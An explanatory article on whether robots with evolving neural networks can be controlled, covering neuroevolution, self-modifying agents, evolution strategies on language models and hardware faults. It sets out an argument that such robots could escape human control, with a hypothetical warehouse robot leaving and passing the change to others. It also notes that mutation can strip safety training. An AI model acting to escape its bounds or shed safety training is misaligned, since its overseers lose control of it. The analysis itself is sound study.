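# Can a robot whose neural network evolves be kept under control?

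## The evolving robot and the argument that it cannot be controlled

An evolving robot is one whose body, control program or both develop through repeated rounds of random change and selection, rather than being designed by an engineer. Evolutionary robotics, the field that studies these machines, emerged in the 1990s. According to *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021), the great majority of the field's publications deal with simulated robots whose shape is fixed and whose control program alone evolves.

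That program is often a neural network, which can keep changing after the robot leaves the workshop. It can change through learning, random mutation, self-modification, software bugs or hardware faults. People have long worried about whether they can control such a robot, that is, keep it within bounds they have set, and a specific argument supports this worry. The argument is easier to follow with a robot small enough to work out by hand.

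### A robot with two weights

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many simple, linked units. Each link has an adjustable number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its link, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after applying a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network compute more than linear functions of its inputs. The weights determine what the network does. When a network turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands, it is the robot's controller.

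Take a robot with two light sensors at the front, left and right, and a wheel on each side. Each sensor drives the opposite wheel, with a weight of 0.5:

- right wheel speed = 0.5 × left sensor reading
- left wheel speed = 0.5 × right sensor reading

Suppose a lamp stands to the left, so that the left sensor reads 1.0 and the right sensor 0.6. The right wheel gets 0.5 and the left wheel 0.3. Because the right wheel covers more ground, the robot turns left and ends up heading for the lamp. The program consists of only two multiplications and has no instructions about lamps or destinations.

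If the left sensor's weight changes from 0.5 to -0.5, the right wheel gets -0.5 and runs backwards. The left wheel still gets 0.3, so the robot swings right, away from the lamp. The difference between the wheel speeds sets how fast it turns. That difference was 0.2 when the robot turned toward the lamp and is now 0.8, so it turns away four times as fast.

Some real robots have been about this simple. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949, and gave each what he called a two-cell nervous system, made of vacuum tubes. Elsie could head for a lamp, steer around an obstacle, and then circle the lamp up close. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, suggests that the two tubes were arguably equivalent to a small modern neural network. Large networks today have billions of weights, and nobody can tell just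 by looking at them what changing the sign of one weight would do.

### One turn of the evolutionary loop

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the ethics of evolving robots, describes them in terms from biology. The genotype is the robot's specification sheet, equivalent to DNA, which evolution copies. The phenotype is the physical robot that the sheet describes, which evolution tests. Mutation randomly changes the genotype of one parent, and recombination randomly mixes the genotypes of two. Selection gives robots that work well a better chance of reproducing, and heredity passes their changes on to their offspring. When the genotype holds the weights of a neural network, the process is called neuroevolution.

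The two-wheeled robot's genotype is a pair of numbers, (0.5, 0.5), which are the weights of the left and right sensors, in that order. The example starts with four robots, the original and three copies that each have a mutation in one weight. The test puts a lamp on the robot's left (sensor readings 1.0 and 0.6) and then on its right (0.6 and 1.0). The result for each position is the difference between the wheel speeds, counted as positive when the robot turns toward the lamp. Fitness, the term for how well a robot does its task, is the sum of the two results in this example.

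| Robot | Genotype | Turn, lamp on left | Turn, lamp on right | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| C | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| D | (-0.5, 0.5) | -0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

D, the robot with the flipped sign, spins to the right wherever the lamp is, so it is badly wrong half the time. Selection keeps B and C and drops the other two. Recombination then produces a child with B's left weight and C's right weight, (0.6, 0.7), whose fitness of 0.52 is higher than either parent's. Another child gets the other two weights, (0.5, 0.5), which makes it identical to the original robot. A new mutation might raise the better child's left weight from 0.6 to 0.65 and its fitness to 0.54. The next generation then goes onto the test floor.

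The same kind of random step produced both C and D, and all the direction in the process came from the test.

Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe robot evolution as a search over rugged terrain, where each point is a possible robot and the height of the ground is its fitness. If only two network weights evolve, the terrain has two horizontal dimensions. Evolving the body as well makes the search space vastly larger and creates a new problem, because a child can inherit a limb from one parent and, from the other, a network that cannot drive it. Eiben's remedy is an infancy between construction and working life, when the robot practises moving and avoiding obstacles. During this period its network learns from feedback, which mutation does not use. Only robots that pass a test may reproduce.

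### Robots that evolved or reproduced in hardware

The usual starting point is the GOLEM project of 2000. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved bodies made of bars and linear actuators (motors that push and pull in a straight line), together with the neural networks that drove them. The evolution took place entirely in simulation. A commercial 3D printer then produced the chosen design. The historical survey *Toward Growing Robots* describes how people assembled the parts by hand, added the motors and did the programming. The finished robots had no sensors.

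Five years later, robots built from modules called Molecubes could construct replicas of themselves. They had no genotype and every replica was identical, so selection could not act on them. For that reason, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues do not count this as evolution proper.

The Tadro robots of 2012 did evolve in hardware, but very slowly. They were swimming "tadpoles" with one light sensor and a controller that turned the brightness of the light into a steering angle for the tail, so they closely resemble the two-wheeled robot. Only the tail evolved, and the genotype held two numbers, for its length and stiffness. In each round, three robots competed to reach and circle a light in a water tank, and the researchers then made new tails by hand out of gelatine. The experiment ran for ten generations, and Eiben notes that building each new one took days to weeks.

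In 2015, a team at Cambridge used a robot arm to build evolving robots. Iida explains in *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* that this "mother" robot glued together "children" from one to five plastic cubes, tested how well each child crawled and based the next generation on the best. The team's technical paper, *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, describes a genotype with one gene per cube. Each gene holds the cube's type, the instructions for attaching it and its motor commands. The fittest children in the last generation did the set task twice as fast as the fittest in the first. The children were not autonomous, since an outside computer drove them, and people had to help with the construction in some of the experiments.

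All of these projects tested robots one at a time or in small heats. The Robot Baby Project of 2016 instead put them in a shared space where they could "meet and mate". *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo et al., 2017) presents the project as a proof of concept. The offspring came out of a "Birth Clinic" (a phrase the trade magazine MD+DI picked up at the time) with a 3D printer, and then joined its parents in the same space.

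The most ambitious attempt is the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration of British and Dutch universities. Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018) reported that it started in 2018 with four years of funding. By 2019 it could build a robot without manual assembly. Software evolves a body plan in simulation, and a printer makes the plastic skeleton. A robot arm inserts a "head organ" that holds the computer and battery, lifts the skeleton off the printer, clips on wheels, sensors and joints, and plugs in their cables, which are ordinary headphone leads. The robot receives its controller wirelessly.

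Angus and colleagues, who worked on that project, acknowledge that it fell short and that much of the trouble was electrical. The cables that supply the motors have some resistance, so they lose voltage equal to the current times the resistance. In a limb with several motors in a chain, the motors further out therefore get a weaker supply. Below a certain voltage, the small computers in the joints reset and the robot fails. As a result, many bodies that evolve without trouble in simulation cannot work as physical machines. The team filtered out or repaired such designs, and found that this reduced the variety of the population and made useful adaptations much harder to reach.

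Eiben said in 2021 that nobody had yet built a complete system for evolving physical robots. He said such a system would need, among other things, a production system, a switch to stop the process and a period of infant learning. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that as of 2022 real robots still did not seem able to reproduce and evolve.

### Which steps still need people

Eiben classifies evolving robot systems by whether people help choose which robots reproduce and whether they help build the offspring. Judging by projects from the last two years, people's work has shrunk a great deal at the design stage but only a little after it.

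Software can now propose and revise designs by itself. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave four of the strongest AI coding agents, systems that write and run programs on their own, a stock of about 3,000 real parts and asked for robots that could cross ten kinds of obstacle. In simulation, the agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks and 48% of the hardest. A genetic algorithm, the standard mutate-and-select loop, solved none of them with the same number of simulations. So the best automatic robot designers at present draw on engineering knowledge they already have rather than on blind mutation.

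The "legged metamachines" that made the news in March 2026 are a similar case. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* presented them as products of simulated evolution. The study, *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), does use the term "genome" for a code of eight numbers that can represent any of hundreds of billions of bodies. But it searched for designs with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to guess which design to try next.

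People still do most of the building. They assembled all 135 of the *RoboBuilder* machines, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing, and they bolted the metamachines together. Where a robot arm does the assembly, as in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, people still have to supply the motors, batteries and circuit boards, because no printer produces a complete working robot.

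People also run the physical tests, which are still necessary. When Nehme and colleagues built a simulator from public data about their parts, none of the 15 designs that passed in it could cross the real course. Tyres slipped and joints pulled apart. After an agent corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos, 66% of the simulated passes held up in reality. The agents could then revise their designs using footage of the failures, but somebody had to build the machine, put it on the course and film it.

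Headlines exaggerate robots' ability to copy themselves more than any other ability. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot that collects spare modules, which fold into a second robot of the same structure and break away. A human operator steered the parent to every module, one command at a time, and judged by eye whether each had docked. The team showed the process once for each of two body types and has not yet tested whether the offspring can produce offspring of its own. The copies are meant to be identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes magnetic bars that join into a tetrahedron, which then picks up another bar and uses it as a walking stick to move over 66.5% faster down a slope. An operator at a keyboard controlled all the physical experiments, in part by triggering pre-programmed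 movements. The metamachines keep moving after losing limbs, but Yu and colleagues state that the machines cannot yet absorb modules, rearrange themselves or make copies.

No neural network kept mutating inside the finished robot in any of these four projects. The metamachines come closest because neural networks drive them, but the training took place in simulation and the walking controllers ran on the hardware without further tuning. The *RoboBuilder* machines run a fixed, timed sequence of motor commands.

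### The argument in five premises

A robot that varies, builds and selects its own successors therefore remains a project. People who work on it already disagree about where it leads. Iida, who built the mother robot, raises the question of danger himself and answers that evolving robots will always stay "within our expected boundaries and control". Eiben, Ellers and colleagues hold that the randomness and complexity of evolution severely weaken human control. The case for the strongest form of the worry, that control is impossible, goes like this:

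1. The robot's neural network goes on changing after release.
2. Some of the changes are random or accidental.
3. Such changes can produce behaviour that nobody foresaw.
4. Nobody can keep behaviour within bounds if nobody foresaw it.
5. Changes that escape the bounds persist and spread.

Conclusion: nobody can control the robot.

The two-wheeled robot can illustrate each step of the argument. Suppose it works in a warehouse at night and has to stay near a lamp in the middle of the floor. Its weights keep changing while it works (1). One night a random change turns the left sensor's weight from 0.5 to -0.5 (2), and the robot, known for going to the lamp, turns away from it (3). Its owners never considered this, so they have nothing in place to stop it, and it rolls out through the door (4). The new weight stays in memory, and when the robot's software is installed in the next batch of robots,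 they leave too (5).

The premise about bounds is stronger than the premise about unforeseen behaviour, because it is a claim that something can never be done, not only that something can happen. The conclusion that nobody can control the robot depends on this stronger premise. Without it, the argument shows only that the robot can surprise its owners.

The premise about persistence is needed separately, to show that a loss of control would last. If an escape left no lasting change in the robot, the owners could retrieve it and restart it, having lost control only briefly. The loss can last only if the change survives the restart, and it can spread only if the change can be copied, for example through a software update that many robots share or through offspring.

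## Mutation, learning and self-modification

The argument starts from the premise that the robot's network keeps changing. Networks change in very different ways, some more worrying than others. Four rules cover most of them. In each rule, θ (the Greek letter theta) is the list of all the weights before the change, and θ' is the list after it. For the two-wheeled robot, θ is (0.5, 0.5).

### Four rules for changing a network

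Mutation adds random noise to the weights:

θ' = θ + σε

Here ε (epsilon) is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ (sigma) sets the size of the changes. With σ = 0.1 and a draw of (1.0, -0.4), the robot's weights become (0.6, 0.46), and its fitness rises from 0.40 to 0.42. The opposite draw was just as likely and would have lowered the fitness to 0.38.

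Gradient learning, which trains nearly all large networks, follows a slope instead:

θ' = θ - η∇L

L is a measure of error that somebody has chosen. Its gradient, ∇L, measures how fast the error rises as each weight rises, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. Suppose the owners want a fitness of 1 and define the error as the square of the shortfall. The robot's fitness is 0.40, so its error is 0.36, and the slope is -0.48 for each weight. With η = 0.1, both weights rise to 0.548 and the error falls to 0.32. The rule doesn't rely on guessing, but it only works if a computer can calculate the slope of the error.

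Plasticity changes a connection according to the activity at its two ends. The classic version is the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

w' = w + ηxy

The Hebbian learning rule adds ηxy to a connection's weight w, where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η is the learning rate. If the lamp is on the left, the left sensor reads 1.0 and the right wheel gets 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the weight between them grows from 0.5 to 0.55. The rule has no error measure, and it strengthens whatever the connection already does. In the robot whose left weight has flipped to -0.5, the same lamp changes that weight to -0.55, and the robot's steering gets worse. Weights can also grow without limit, so engineers usually add a cap or a slow decay.

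In self-modification, the system works out its own successor:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ (tau) is the record of what the system observed and did, r is the feedback it received, and f is whatever procedure turns these into a new version. For example, a robot might go through its log, find that it turned too slowly when the lamp was on its right, and raise its own right weight. The rule comes from *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), who apply it to agents built on language models. In their version, the whole agent changes, including its model, instructions, memory and tools. They count an agent as self-evolving only if its changes come from its own experience, last beyond the current task, and result at least partly from exploration or learning that it starts itself. They concede that an agent that does all this without people is still an aspiration.

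The first three rules specify the arithmetic, while the fourth specifies only who runs it. Gao and colleagues deliberately define self-evolution by where the autonomy lies, not by the algorithm, so f could contain a gradient step, a rewritten program or random noise. A robot's owners can therefore know that it modifies itself without knowing whether the changes are random.

### Why mutation is harder on a large network

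In a large network, a mutation that changes every weight by a tiny amount is a large step overall. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of the step is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if each of d weights changes by about σ, the length is about σ√d. With σ = 0.001, that is 0.0014 for the two-wheeled robot and about 32 for a network with a billion weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard deviation of the length is only about σ/√2, or 0.0007 here, so practically every mutant of the large network is about the same distance from its parent.

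Mutation damages a well-tuned network because of curvature, not distance alone. A step of length 32 spread over a billion directions covers only about 0.001 along any one of them, but some combinations of weights are sensitive, and moving them either way makes the network worse. These losses all have the same sign, so they add up, while the effects of slope cancel out on average because a slope helps some mutants and hurts others. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified model, the average loss grows with the square of σ, the size of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the damage.

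For decades this limited neuroevolution to networks with tens or hundreds of weights. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain that changing a few weights at a time takes too many generations, while changing them all tends to wreck what the network can do. Their method makes smaller changes to the weights that most affect the network's outputs. While the parent network runs, the computer stores a sample of its inputs. It then calculates how strongly the outputs for those inputs depend on each weight, and divides each random change by that sensitivity. If dirt on the two-wheeled robot's right sensor halved its readings, the weight for that sensor would have half as much effect, and the method would make changes to it twice as large.

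The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that had to find its way through a maze, using a network with 16 hidden layers and 1,266 weights. Only one version of the method succeeded in all 20 runs, although ordinary mutation had nearly caught up by the end. Another version, which needs less computation, beat ordinary mutation on networks of up to 101 layers and on others with about a million weights. "Safe" here means that a child behaves much like its parent on inputs the parent has already received. That behaviour can still be harmful, so if a robot already drove into people, its offspring would very probably do the same.

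### How often a random change helps

The best recent measurements come from language models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 mutants of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with σ = 0.005. They tested the mutants on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, none of the mutants matched the original on GSM8K and 8% did on Countdown. In the largest, with 32 billion, the shares were 64% and 60%. These shares include both harmless and useful mutations, so more than a third of mutations were harmful even in the largest model.

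Across seven tasks, the mutants that improved most on one tended to get worse at others, and a model could lose part of its safety training while improving at arithmetic. Some of the gains were also shallow. Gan and Isola built a system that takes the best 50 of several thousand mutants and lets them vote on each answer. In a 3-billion-weight model, it got 19.0% of the GSM8K questions right only by fixing the format of answers that were already correct, and 12.3% by correcting the answer itself. The method achieved almost nothing on untrained networks.

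Mutations did much more harm in Dailey and colleagues' experiment than in Gan and Isola's, even though the noise was five times weaker. Dailey and colleagues tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to solve small Sudoku puzzles, and for most of the run practically every mutant was worse than its parent. The harm depended on how well the model already did the task. In the untuned model, noise barely changed the average score. After 100 rounds of tuning, noise reliably lowered it, and after 500 rounds the typical mutant scored several standard deviations below its parent. Random changes are therefore most likely to help a network that is still mediocre at its task. A robot controller that does its job well is probably closer to the tuned model, although neither team tested one.

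### Tuning language models with random noise

Mutation can improve a large network surprisingly well, even if nearly all mutants are worse. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it on all the weights of seven language models, the largest with 8 billion. Each round made 30 noisy copies of the model, scored them on the puzzle Countdown, and combined the results into one new model. Accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 and at most 21.4 points for two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which use gradients to make well-scored answers more likely. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model went from 31.2% to 66.8% with mutation, and the best reinforcement-learning result for it was 55.1%. The comparison covers a single puzzle, but it was not set up to favour mutation, since the team tuned the settings of the rival methods for each model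 and used one fixed group of settings for its own.

The method belongs to a family called evolution strategies, and its update rule is:

θ' = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

N is the number of mutated copies, α (alpha) sets the size of the step, and each ε is the noise in one copy. Each Z is the number of standard deviations that copy's score is above or below the copies' average. Suppose the parent scores 50 and three copies score 40, 42 and 44. Their Z values are about -1.2, 0 and 1.2. The parent moves towards the noise in the copy that scored 44 and away from the noise in the copy that scored 40, even though all three copies scored worse than the parent.

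Dailey and colleagues' model could keep improving while nearly all its offspring were inferior, because averaging the noise from 30 mutants cancels much of the random part and preserves the part that helps. With their settings, each mutant lay about 84 units from the parent, but the parent moved only about 8, which greatly reduces the loss from curvature. They estimated that even in that short step, the model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a helpful one. When they instead moved the parent a short way towards only the best of the 30 mutants, the model still improved, but less.

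Other teams have made the method more efficient and applied it to larger models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compact way to generate the noise, which made it possible to test populations of more than a million. The team also used the method to train a small language model from scratch without gradients. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model trained with gradients, but the two networks had different designs, so the improvement may not be due to the training method. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) refined the technique on models of up to 14 billion weights. In the same running time, the largest model scored 7.9 points higher on GSM8K than it did with the 2025 version.

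Sarkar and colleagues also proved that mutation and gradient learning can converge. If the noise shrinks fast enough as networks grow, so that the step length σ√d goes to zero, the averaged update from mutation approaches the gradient. Mutation still works differently, because it needs only scores while gradient learning needs a slope, but with a large enough population it can produce much the same update.

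Evolution strategies, which change a network's weights at random, can be at least as predictable as reinforcement learning. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and produced no nonsense in their runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but have not yet confirmed, that this is because evolution strategies add noise to the weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting scores badly.

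### What proposes a change and what keeps it

The word "evolving" doesn't distinguish between how a change arises and how it is selected. In biological evolution, mutation produces changes and survival determines which ones remain, but engineers can choose the source of changes and the selection method independently.

In a simple case close to biology, Bartsev (2026), in *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, evolved networks with as few as six units to recognise signals in a stream. The program adds a random amount to every weight to make one variant, and subtracts the same amounts to make another. It runs both alongside the original and keeps whichever of the three makes the smallest error.

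Proposals can also come from a model that has learned what tends to work. In *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy*, Hartl, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on earlier variants and their fitness, then used it to generate the offspring. In one test, the best solution switched between two places every few generations. The population followed it, while a standard evolutionary method stayed stuck near one of the two places. People can also steer these proposals without changing the fitness score. For example, the team could ask for controllers that balance a pole on a cart and also drive the cart to a chosen spot.

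| System | What proposes a change | What decides whether it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian plasticity | Activity at both ends of a connection | Nothing: every change stays |
| Gradient learning | The slope of the error | Nothing: every step stays |
| Bartsev's networks | Random noise | The smallest error of three |
| Safe mutation (Lehman and colleagues) | Random noise, scaled by its effect on outputs | The score on the task |
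| Evolution strategies (Qiu and colleagues) | Random noise | Scores set each copy's share in an average |
| Diffusion-model evolution (Hartl and colleagues) | A network trained on past variants | Fitness |
| Self-evolving agents (Gao and colleagues) | The agent, from its record and feedback | An outside score or the agent's own assessment |

The systems that change at random all have a test in the right-hand column. The two without a test, plasticity and gradient learning, are not usually called mutation. People may later throw out a network that learned badly, but a robot that learns on the job will already have acted on each change. A worried owner should therefore look at the right-hand column first. The worst combination is a random change with no test, such as a hardware fault that flips a bit in the robot's memory.

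### How far the comparison with biology holds

Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation's chance of happening does not depend on whether it would help the organism. Mutation can be blind in this sense even though some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. The noise in evolution strategies is blind by this standard, because the computer draws it before scoring anything. Safe mutation is a halfway case, because it takes account of how much a change will alter the outputs but not of whether the alteration is good.

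In the rest of Bartsev's biological analogy, the weights correspond to heredity, the random amounts to variation, and the error measure to success in reproduction and competition. His results also show that a network's behaviour can be predictable, at least on the signals that the test covered, even when its weights depend on chance. Networks that did the same task perfectly ended up with different weights, which fell into 8 distinct clusters for one task and 16 for another. The clusters arise because swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs around one of them, leaves the network's function unchanged.

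These methods differ from biological evolution in other ways. The noise changes every weight at once, whereas a biological mutation usually alters a small part of the DNA. People also choose the score, but nobody chooses what counts as fitness for a wild animal. The most important difference for control is that a network's copies inherit what it has learned, while an animal doesn't pass on what it learns through its genes. Learning changes the same weights that mutation does, and copying the file copies both kinds of change. A bad habit that one robot has learned can therefore spread to others as easily as a mutation can.

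Changes proposed by a language model differ most from biological mutation. The model reads the existing program and the record of its failures, then writes an edit that looks likely to fix them. It picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different edits. But the changes aren't blind, because helpful edits are much more probable than they would be if the model ignored the problem. The effect can be large, as the *RoboBuilder* agents' easy win over a genetic algorithm suggests. The model can still misread the failure, or fix it in a way that the owners would hate.

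Self-modification resembles mutation when a system makes random changes to itself and uses a test to choose among them. A robot that added noise to its own weights overnight, tried each version in a simulator and kept the best would be evolving in a sense Bartsev would recognise. A robot that retrains itself on its own records by gradient learning, or rewrites its code after reading its log, would not, because those changes are directed. Some systems mix the two approaches. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that uses a language model to propose edits to its own code but keeps a population of the results. The premise that changes are random or accidental hardly applies to directed changes. A random mutation could take the robot out of the warehouse by accident, but most such mutations would probably ruin its steering as well. If leaving improves the score, a directed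 change can make the robot leave with its steering intact.

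## Bugs and hardware faults

Programming mistakes, particles from space that flip bits in memory, and worn-out chips can all change a robot's network without any training or evolution. These are the most clearly accidental changes in the argument, and they aren't kept or discarded based on a score. How much they threaten control depends on what they do to a network, how often they happen and whether the owners can prevent them.

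### Bugs, flipped bits and worn chips

A software bug is a mistake in the program, so every copy of the program contains it. If the code in one robot swaps the left and right sensors, the whole batch has the same problem, and reinstalling the same version doesn't fix it.

A transient error, or soft error, is a temporary disturbance in a chip. According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), these errors typically flip random bits in a model's weights or intermediate results without damaging the device. A flip in an intermediate result, such as one sensor reading multiplied by its weight, spoils one motor command before the next reading overwrites the result. But if the flip hits a stored weight, every later command uses the wrong number until somebody reloads the network.

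A permanent defect makes a chip repeatedly compute or store things wrongly. Reloading replaces the bad numbers, but the chip will produce more of them. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a faulty GPU, the type of chip that trains most large networks. It passed every test after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later. Defects can also be erratic. The team ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU that had already made errors, and only one run went wrong.

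Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no error, whatever its cause. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) lists three possible outcomes of a soft error: the output stays the same, the program stops with an error, or silent data corruption occurs. For a robot that can safely stand still, stopping with an error is much better than silent corruption, because the owners know that something is wrong.

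Bugs and hardware faults are easy to confuse. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defective GPU that got a simple remainder calculation wrong. The program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. Engineers usually suspect the code first and can lose weeks that way. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, traced an alarm for corrupted hardware to a bug that wrote data outside its allotted memory.

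### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Computers often store a weight as 32 bits. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent e, and 23 hold the fraction f. The value of the weight is:

(-1)^s × 2^(e - 127) × (1 + f/2^23)

The two-wheeled robot's weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0, which gives 2^(-1) × 1. The table shows what happens if one bit of the left sensor's weight flips while the right sensor's weight stays at 0.5. A positive number means the robot turns toward the lamp.

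| Bit that flips | New left weight | Turn, lamp on left | Turn, lamp on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.70 | -0.10 |
| Second-to-last exponent bit | 0.125 | -0.175 | 0.425 |
| Sign bit | -0.5 | -0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about -1.0 × 10^38 |

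Any of the 23 fraction bits can flip and the robot will still turn toward the lamp on either side. Flipping any of the five exponent bits missing from the table shrinks the weight to about 0.03 or less, which has much the same effect as a weight of 0.125. So nine of the 32 possible flips break the robot, each by making it turn in one direction wherever the lamp is. Flipping the top exponent bit also produces an absurd wheel speed, which a fixed limit on motor commands would cap.

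Many large networks use a shorter 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. A weight of 0.5 still has nine dangerous bits, but they are now more than half of the total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit one.

### Random flips in large networks

A language model has billions of weights, and most random bit flips in them do very little. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested this on models that store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. They flipped no bits in the scales, so no flip could move a weight by more than 128 steps, and a jump to 10^38 was impossible.

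One of the models was OPT-125M, which dates from 2022 and has 125 million weights, tiny by current standards. In each of 500 trials, every bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Liu and Chen then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model's prediction of the next word is split between. Perplexity rose above 100, which they counted as a collapse, in 26 trials (5.2%), and the worst reached 6,442. In most trials it stayed close to normal.

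Some of the collapses were each caused by a single flipped bit, since replaying that flip alone was enough to ruin the model. One flip can do this because the error in a weight is multiplied by the signal the weight receives. In the two-wheeled robot, the error in a wheel's speed equals the error in the weight times the sensor reading, so a bad weight matters more when its sensor is brightly lit. In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, the damaged weights received a signal about 30 times as strong as their neighbours did.

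Newer models mostly did better. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four others at the same error rate. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B collapsed in 0.1% of trials and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 0.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 3.4%, so neither size nor age reliably predicts how often a model collapses. The test was also extremely harsh, with about 15.7 million flips per trial among the 7 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B.

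Bit flips that an attacker chooses are far more dangerous than random ones. Across eight models, between 2 and 18 chosen flips pushed perplexity past 100, while most trials with millions of random flips did not. Reports that a handful of flips can destroy a network are therefore true, but they concern sabotage and are weak evidence about accidents.

Liu and Chen's remedy spreads each strong signal across many weights, so that no single weight matters as much. With it, none of the four models collapsed in 1,000 trials, although they warn that this doesn't mean the risk is zero. The remedy increased running time by 0.5% to 14.1%, depending on the model and the stage of the work.

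### Faults during learning

If a bit flips while a finished network is in use, reloading the network removes the error. A fault during learning can corrupt the saved weights, and later updates then build on the error.

In the two-wheeled robot, the first step of gradient learning raised both weights from 0.5 to 0.548. If a fault reverses the sign of the left weight's slope during that step only, the left weight falls to 0.452 while the right one still rises to 0.548. Every later step is correct, but the correct slope is the same for both weights, so they rise together and stay 0.096 apart. They end at about (1.202, 1.298) instead of (1.25, 1.25). The robot still reaches the target fitness of 1, so the error measure does not reveal that the fault has permanently changed the network.

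Something similar happens in real networks. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed incorrectly. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The software was fully deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result, down to the last bit), so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

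Within a single step, the faults never changed the gradient by more than 5.1% of its length. Over many steps, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the error measure stayed practically identical. One machine made its first mistake only after 450 steps, and its model then quickly drifted away too. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault only moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the error landscape causes the rest of the drift.

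Even when faults changed the course of training, the resulting model was usually just as good. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on question-answering tasks, the faults changed no more answers than shuffling the training data did. The exception was one machine, where errors caused a spike near the end of training on one task and the final model got no questions right. On two other machines, a spike came earlier and the model had time to recover.

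The damage from such faults also depends on when they occur. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced errors while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors caused brief spikes, some caused lasting drift, and some turned numbers into invalid values that spread through the network. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, found that the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was. A robot making small adjustments to an existing skill is probably less vulnerable to these faults than one learning something new.

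### How often chips go wrong

In the best count so far, Lei and colleagues monitored ByteDance's training runs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent corruption. That is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 220 years of continuous work for a single GPU. At that rate, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite similar figures from other companies, including Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini and Meta's report of six interruptions in 54 days.

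Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid value in the error measure. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the monitoring checked only a sample of some calculations.

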